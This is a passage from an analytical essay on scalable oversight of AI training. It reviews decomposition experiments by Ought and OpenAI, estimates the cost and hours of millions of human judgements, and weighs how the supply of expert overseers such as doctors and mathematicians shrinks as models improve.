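The research organisation Ought studied that question in experiments (Ought, 2018) where groups of seven to ten people worked online for an hour at a time, mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Each person saw one piece of the problem and usually had 90 seconds to answer it or split it further. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few of the questions they tried.

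Participants came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, confirmed that they knew the research background, but they still had to learn how to split questions. Ought decided that it needed a stable group to build up this expertise. It also came to prefer limiting the amount of text, for example to 400 characters, because short deadlines made people frantic. Ought was confident that the group could learn to solve these questions reliably, but doubted that the experiments had reached the hardest part of the problem.

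In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans report a related Ought experiment from late 2018. The 103 volunteer programmers took turns on mathematical programming problems, each working for ten minutes before passing notes and code to a stranger. They solved four of 40 problems in 48 hours of work, an average of 72 minutes for each problem attempted. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so if the relay was slower than that, it was likely to leave many unfinished. Ought also acknowledged that some players could not have solved the problems alone.

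On one problem, a single wrong line of code survived to the end of a chain of 41 people, because nobody could understand the program well enough in ten minutes to find it. One participant recalled spending an entire turn reading a ten-page document of earlier attempts. The same person made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. A good participant therefore had to prepare work for the next person as well as write code.

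Ought (2020) then tested people who only had to judge the pieces. An "expert", meaning someone with access to a whole film review, wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. The judges had not read the review, and each saw one step of the argument without the others. A claim passed only if every step passed. Ought analysed 2,722 judgements on arguments about 49 reviews.

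| What the judges saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% |
| The claim with quotations for and against it | 65% |
| One step at a time, in an argument with subclaims | 69% |

A judge who called every claim false would have been right 51% of the time. The figures in the table are also too favourable, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the results. Under two other rules, accuracy on the arguments with subclaims fell to 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely. They also tended to believe what they read, giving most steps more than a 50% chance of being true even when the experts had made them false. The rule that produced the 69% figure compensated for this by relying almost entirely on the most sceptical judge of each step.

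Ought examined the nine false claims that passed under one of the less favourable rules. In eight, judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but the reviewer had been pleased about its artistic approach to history, not its political message. Noticing this takes close reading rather than knowledge of film. The experts who built the arguments also made mistakes, which contributed to eight of the 12 cases in which true claims failed.

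### Judging summaries of books part by part

OpenAI used splitting to train GPT-3 to summarise novels, a task that people could do but only slowly (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). The novels averaged more than 100,000 words, and an annotator would normally have to read one before comparing two summaries of it. Wu and colleagues estimate that reading the novel would have made each judgement more than 50 times as expensive.

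A simple program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised them. It then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. If each round cuts the text to an eighth of its length, 100,000 words become 12,500, then about 1,600, then about 200. Trained annotators wrote some of the summaries and compared pairs written by the model. They judged each summary only against the text it was made from. Above the lowest level, that text was a set of other summaries.

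For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books from 2020 that were not in the model's training data. Two annotators read each book in full, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, and human summaries sometimes received these scores too. But on average the model's summaries were clearly worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

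Training on only the first 10 to 13 passages of each book, and on the summary that combined them, worked about as well as training on the whole tree. This is encouraging for oversight because judgements of small, easy pieces improved the model's summaries of entire books. But scores were lower for whole books than for any separate step, since mistakes at each level carried over to the next.

Some mistakes came from the splitting itself. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a proposal of marriage. An annotator with only that passage might have approved the summary, and a professor of literature would have had little advantage. Annotators at higher levels would have seen only the mistaken summary. Wu and colleagues also mention clues in a mystery that become important only later, and love or resentment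 that builds slowly through details too small for a chapter summary.

Every book could be split in the same way, so no annotator had to decide how to do it. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary careful readers can supervise pieces of a large task, but it did not test whether they can decide how to split one, which is the skill Anna needed.

### Decomposition by models in 2025 and 2026

More recent systems often let a model split the question. The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) distinguishes these from systems in which human designers fix every subtask in advance. Fixed subtasks suit work with a well-known procedure, such as designing, writing, reviewing and testing software. They also let designers add checks for weaknesses that a model might not detect in itself. But designers can't adapt them to each new case. For example, a pharmacologist's standard questions might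 not fit a patient with a rare liver disease.

*DAIS* (2026) applies splitting to training. It usually divides a stronger model's written reasoning into two to five subtasks. Each subtask must matter to the answer, involve one distinct operation, and be something the trained model can answer from the information supplied with it. Anna's questions had to meet much the same standards, but in *DAIS* no human overseer applies them. Zhou and colleagues' system for writing website specifications also leaves the splitting to a model, but it keeps a person involved.

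If a model splits the simvastatin question into subquestions, the bookkeeper no longer has to know that enzymes matter. They may still have to check that the subquestions are enough to settle the original question. That should be easier than coming up with them, but it requires noticing what is missing, which Ought's judges often failed to do even with arguments about film reviews.

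## How many people qualify, and how many are needed

Any careful reader, such as a bookkeeper, might be able to check that a list of subquestions is complete, but far fewer people qualify if the job requires a pharmacologist. Whether either group is too small depends on how many judgements training requires and how long each one takes.

### Ten million judgements

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell didn't know how many human judgements it would take to align an AI system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They could not rule out millions or even tens of millions of short judgements, made by a workforce of thousands to tens of thousands of people. More samples mean less noise, so they argued that a developer who is unsure of the right number should want a lot.

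Ten million judgements of ten minutes each would take 1.67 million hours, or about 830 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. If 10,000 people shared the work, each would do about 167 hours, or about 17 weeks at ten hours a week.

The ten minutes are an assumption, and the time real tasks take varies widely. Undergraduates who checked conversations with AI tutors for *SafeTutors* (2026) spent about 2.5 minutes on a single exchange. Annotators for *MRMR* (2025), a test of how well systems find expert-level documents and images, averaged ten minutes a question. Irving and Askell wanted judges to spend no more than 15 to 20 minutes on their sample debate about quantum computing. In *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes to find and explain the contradictions between two peer reviews of a scientific paper. Writing an answer takes longer. The Information's *Mercor’s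 Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project that paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer research questions in biology, which took about two hours each.

| Task | Time for each | Full-time years for ten million |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange with an AI tutor | 2.5 minutes | 210 |
| One expert-level question in *MRMR* | 10 minutes | 830 |
| One debate on quantum computing | 15–20 minutes | 1,250–1,670 |
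| Two conflicting peer reviews | 30–40 minutes | 2,500–3,330 |
| One written answer in biology | 2 hours | 10,000 |

### What the hours would cost

Wages vary even more than times. Prolific sets a minimum of $8 an hour and recommends at least $12. It advertises up to $25 for general AI trainers and up to $150 for lawyers. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) offered $30 to $40 through Upwork for people with or working towards a PhD in computer science. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* showed a median of $50 across 3,262 advertised rates in December 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of offers of up to $400 for civil rights attorneys and $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics.

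| Hourly rate | Cost of 1.67 million hours |
|---|---|
| $8 (Prolific's minimum) | $13 million |
| $12 (Prolific's recommendation) | $20 million |
| $30–40 (computer scientists through Upwork) | $50–67 million |
| $50 (median advertised rate) | $83 million |
| $150 (lawyers on Prolific, at most) | $250 million |
| $400 (civil rights attorneys, at most) | $667 million |

Pay for the same qualification can vary widely. In December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* put the median advertised rate for medicine and nursing at $180 an hour on one platform, Handshake AI, and $37 on another, Invisible. Some of that gap comes from hiring in different countries. *MRMR* paid people a base rate of $7 an hour to annotate questions in their own academic subjects. That was competitive with teaching assistants' wages at their universities but lower than Prolific's minimum for any participant.

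A developer also pays for work it discards. Hartmann paid 41 crowdworkers who claimed expertise in English but kept the labels of only 18, which raised the cost of 100 usable labels from $40.98 to $93.33. The local linguistics students cost $68.75 per 100 labels if none of their labels are discarded. Testing people before hiring them is much cheaper. If half of 20,000 applicants passed a paid 90-minute interview, like the one the computer scientists on Upwork had, the interviews would add 30,000 hours, less than 2% of the total.

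Large AI companies can afford even the higher totals, since together they already pay professionals billions of dollars to write grading criteria. They can probably hire enough people for judgements that most educated people could make, but there might not be enough specialists to hire for judgements that require expertise.

### From a profession to a panel

We can estimate the size of a panel by starting with everyone in a field and removing those who can't or won't do the work. The table does this for medicine and for one branch of research mathematics, and every percentage in it is an assumption. The United States has about a million practising doctors. US universities award roughly 2,000 doctorates a year in mathematics and statistics, and awarded fewer in earlier decades, so perhaps 45,000 people have earned one there in the past 30 years.

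| Step | Medicine | One branch of mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting group | 1,000,000 | 45,000 |
| Trained in the right field (100% and 2%) | 1,000,000 | 900 |
| Still active in it (100% and one third) | 1,000,000 | 300 |
| Able to work in English (100%) | 1,000,000 | 300 |
| Willing to take the job (2%) | 20,000 | 6 |
| Pass screening (50%) | 10,000 | 3 |
| Hours a year, at 10 a week for 46 weeks | 4.6 million | 1,380 |

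Two of these assumptions, the pass rate and the weekly hours, have some evidence behind them, but the 2% who are willing is a guess. Hartmann kept 44% of the self-declared experts from the crowd, and in the debate experiments Parrish and colleagues kept half of their freelancers and Khan and colleagues kept 70% of their judges. These researchers partly chose how many to keep, so a stricter developer would have a lower pass rate. A San Francisco children's doctor in Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) does ten hours of this work a week, and Mercor's job advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* lists 10 to 20.

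On these assumptions, American doctors could supply more than twice the 1.67 million hours needed, and would still supply enough if only 0.7% of them volunteered. Far fewer people qualify when a question needs more than a general medical education. A specialty with 1% of the country's doctors would yield a panel of 100 and 46,000 hours a year. Language can limit the panel just as much. Iceland has fewer than 2,000 doctors, so the same rates would give a developer at most 20 people to judge medical advice in Icelandic.

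The three mathematicians could make about 8,300 ten-minute judgements a year, less than a thousandth of the ten million needed. They also couldn't referee a research proof in ten minutes. If each proof took 40 hours, they could referee 34 a year. Higher pay or more interesting work might persuade a fifth of the 300 active researchers to take part, but only 30 of them would remain after screening. Recruiting abroad would also help, but probably not enough to meet the need, since a small branch of mathematics has few researchers in any country.

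### The expert market of 2025 and 2026

Developers have been moving from generalists to specialists. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI told many of the people training its Grok chatbot that it no longer needed most of its "generalist AI tutor positions", according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). It also said it would immediately expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, hiring in science, finance, medicine and other fields. By March 2026 it wanted portfolio managers and credit analysts who could teach Grok about distressed investing and mortgage-backed securities, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026).

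That expansion was interrupted at xAI. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported in June that the company had stopped recruiting these specialists, and a few days later Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported that its human data team had hundreds of experts. One employer's pause is weak evidence about the whole market, particularly as xAI hired its own specialists while rivals typically relied on contractors from outside firms.

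The outside firms grew. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) named Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing as companies that recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors for AI developers. Mercor was then paying contractors over $1.5 million a day, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, while Surge AI offered up to $1,000 an hour for the expertise of startup chief executives. Two Mercor engineers reported that the company's payments had reached $2 million a day by May 2026 (Brazeal and Shimozawa, *When you go from $2 million a month*, 2026). Mercor put the figure at over $3 million in later job advertisements and over $4 million on its website late in the year.

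It is much harder to say how many people do this work, because the firms count different things. Mercor advertises more than five million experts, but Brazeal and Shimozawa put the number who work in a given week at just over 30,000. If both figures describe the same pool, about 0.6% of it works in a given week. According to a profile by AI Engineer, Surge AI's chief executive estimated in 2025 that the company worked with more than a million contractors, whereas the investment research firm Sacra gives about 50,000 expert contractors. Scale AI claims more than 700,000, according to beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, but that figure covers everyone from PhDs to people with any college degree. A developer looking for a cardiologist can't learn much from any of these totals, and several firms may count the same person.

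Payments are a better guide than headcounts because a firm pays only people who work. Mercor lists an average rate of $90 an hour, so $4 million a day would buy about 44,000 hours. At that pace, one company's contractors would work 1.67 million hours in 38 days. The estimate is rough because contracted rates may differ from what people earn per hour, and much of the work is writing tasks and rubrics instead of judging answers. But it suggests that the industry now routinely supplies, in a couple of months, the number of hours that Irving and Askell could not rule out needing in 2019.

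The payments can also be used to check the hours assumed for the medical panel. In May 2026, $2 million a day shared among 30,000 people came to about $470 a week each, the pay for about five hours at $90 an hour. If doctors worked five hours a week instead of ten, the panel would supply 2.3 million hours a year, which is still enough. The bigger doubt is whether enough doctors would agree to do the work. The 20,000 willing doctors in the table would equal two-thirds of everyone who worked for Mercor in a typical week that spring, across all professions and countries. No firm has shown that it can recruit that many people from one profession in one country.

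Supply also depends on how well other jobs pay and how easy they are to find. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who do the work on the side, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Many would presumably leave if their usual employers began hiring again. Doctors need the work less, so a developer that wants them has to compete with what they earn in a clinic.

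### What happens to the pool as models improve

Suppose a developer wants only overseers who are better than the model at the task, and ability among the 10,000 doctors who passed screening follows a bell curve. If the model is as good as the average doctor on the panel, half of them qualify. Each further improvement of the same size, measured in standard deviations, disqualifies a larger share of the remaining doctors than the one before.

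| Model's ability | Doctors who are better | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the panel | 5,000 | 2.3 million |
| 1 standard deviation above | 1,590 | 730,000 |
| 2 standard deviations above | 230 | 105,000 |
| 3 standard deviations above | 14 | 6,200 |

The first step divides the panel by about three, the second by seven and the third by 17, so a profession of a million people ends up with a panel not much larger than the one for a small branch of mathematics. Panels shrink at different times in different fields. Mercor's website lists tests that it built with other companies, and in late 2026 the best model scored 27.4% on legal tasks, 48.3% on engineering projects, 67.6% on software and 71.5% on accounting. These scores have no human baseline, and Mercor benefits from tests that models fail because it sells expert labour. The scores still suggest that lawyers will remain useful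 overseers for longer than accountants.

But the requirement in the table is stricter than necessary. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers were less accurate than an AI, yet improved on its results by judging only the sentences it was least sure about. Critics and opposing debaters can also point out flaws that an overseer couldn't have found. In theory, a debate needs only a few dozen human checks.

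Developers can also ask experts to write rubrics, which last longer than a vote. The training run in *Autorubric* needed rubrics for only 402 prompts. Assuming each one took a specialist an hour to write, the set would take 402 hours, or about 13 weeks for a panel of three mathematicians. Rubrics can't cover every new mistake, so the specialists would have to revise them as the model changed, but that is far less work than making ten million judgements.

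### Checking the statement instead of the proof

Proof checkers can also save experts' time in mathematics. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. If it accepts a proof, nobody has to referee the argument, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement being proved matches what mathematicians meant.

A proof checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. For example, a number is perfect if the divisors smaller than itself add up to it, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Someone who wants to know whether an odd perfect number exists could be given a proof that no odd number greater than 1 equals the sum of all its divisors. This theorem looks like an answer, but it is trivial. A number's divisors include 1 and the number itself, which already add up to too much, so the checker would accept a short proof. Spotting the error takes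 someone who knows the definition and reads carefully, but not necessarily a number theorist.

In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. Both came with versions for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The theorem concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with rows a, b and c, d, it is ad + bc. The theorem is that as the grid grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the number of rows n, such as n² or n¹⁰⁰.

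A person checking the formal statement would look for "every polynomial", because a statement that ruled out only methods with at most n² steps would be true but much weaker. Mistakes like this are dangerous because they make the claim easier to prove than the original. Some other mistakes would do no harm, because they make the statement false and so impossible to prove. For example, in a number system where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent becomes the determinant (ad − bc), which is easy to compute. The checker also has to confirm that the proof relies on no extra assumptions, which Lean can list.

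Only a handful of specialists could referee a long proof in algebraic complexity theory, but many more mathematicians and computer scientists could check its main statement, because they know or could learn the definitions in it. If checking a statement took four hours instead of the 40 assumed for a proof, the panel of three mathematicians could check 345 statements a year in its 1,380 available hours.

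Few other fields can use this substitute. A bookkeeper can't use Lean to check whether simvastatin and clarithromycin are safe together, because "safe" has no formal definition from which to derive the answer. Software is in between, since programmers can specify exactly what some programs should do. Even in software, writing down what users want may be the hardest part.

### Whether time is scarcer than ability

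The forum post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that discussions of oversight put too much weight on AI actions that no human could ever understand. More commonly, it argues, people could understand any one action if they spent long enough on it, but the system takes far too many actions for people to study each one that closely. In an example from the comments, an AI agent submits a change to a company's software, and a reviewer has to judge how good the change is and whether it introduces a security hole. That may mean reading the surrounding code, the new tests and a record of everything the agent did.

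The time available for each action is then what matters. A budget of $20 million buys 200,000 hours at $100 an hour. That allows 72 seconds per action for ten million actions, two hours for 100,000, or 200 hours for 1,000. The post suggests that larger models may learn more from each label, in which case developers should collect far fewer labels and spend much more on each. One commenter pointed to a study in which larger models learned from fewer examples, though it involved several AI agents training together.

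The rule for random errors gives an idea of when slower judgements are worthwhile. A reviewer who makes 30% errors in ten minutes can usefully take up to 40 minutes if that cuts the error rate to 10%, because each slower label is then worth about four of the quicker ones. Long reviews also add delay, which the post calls latency. An agent may have to wait for a verdict before it can continue, and training on new outputs works less well when the labels arrive late.

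If time is the main constraint, giving people more of it should make them much more accurate. The experiments support this for some kinds of work. People who judged questions about stories after five minutes' reading lacked time rather than understanding. In Ought's relay, ten minutes was too short for programmers to find a faulty line in a stranger's code. Michael and colleagues traced a third of their judges' mistakes to deciding too soon.

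Other experiments count against it. GPQA's skilled outsiders typically spent over half an hour on each science question and still did far worse than specialists. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers ended up no more accurate than the model they were checking, even after researching each question online. Many of these people could probably have succeeded with a month per question, but they would have spent most of that month learning the subject.

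An expert has already spent the time needed to learn a subject. If a bookkeeper could learn enough pharmacology in 1,000 hours to judge questions about drugs, that would be far too long to spend for a single question. Spread over 10,000 questions, it would be six minutes each, less than the ten minutes needed to judge each one. So for a large and stable subject, a developer can train people, as medical schools do. For a question that comes up once, or in a branch of mathematics that takes ten years to master, it has to find somebody who already knows the subject.

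Pay also suggests that developers are short of skilled people rather than human attention in general. An hour of a lawyer's time on Prolific can cost six times as much as an hour of a general AI trainer's time there. Part of that premium reflects what lawyers can earn elsewhere, but developers would not pay it if general trainers could do the same work by taking six times as long.

More time also probably won't solve every problem an overseer faces. A researcher who agreed with the post said in the comments that obfuscated arguments are a case where the difficulty is not only one of quantity. In the forged receipts example, a judge with a large enough budget could find the flaw by having all 1,000 boxes tested. With more layers of argument, the number of places to check multiplies until no realistic number of hours or experts could cover them.
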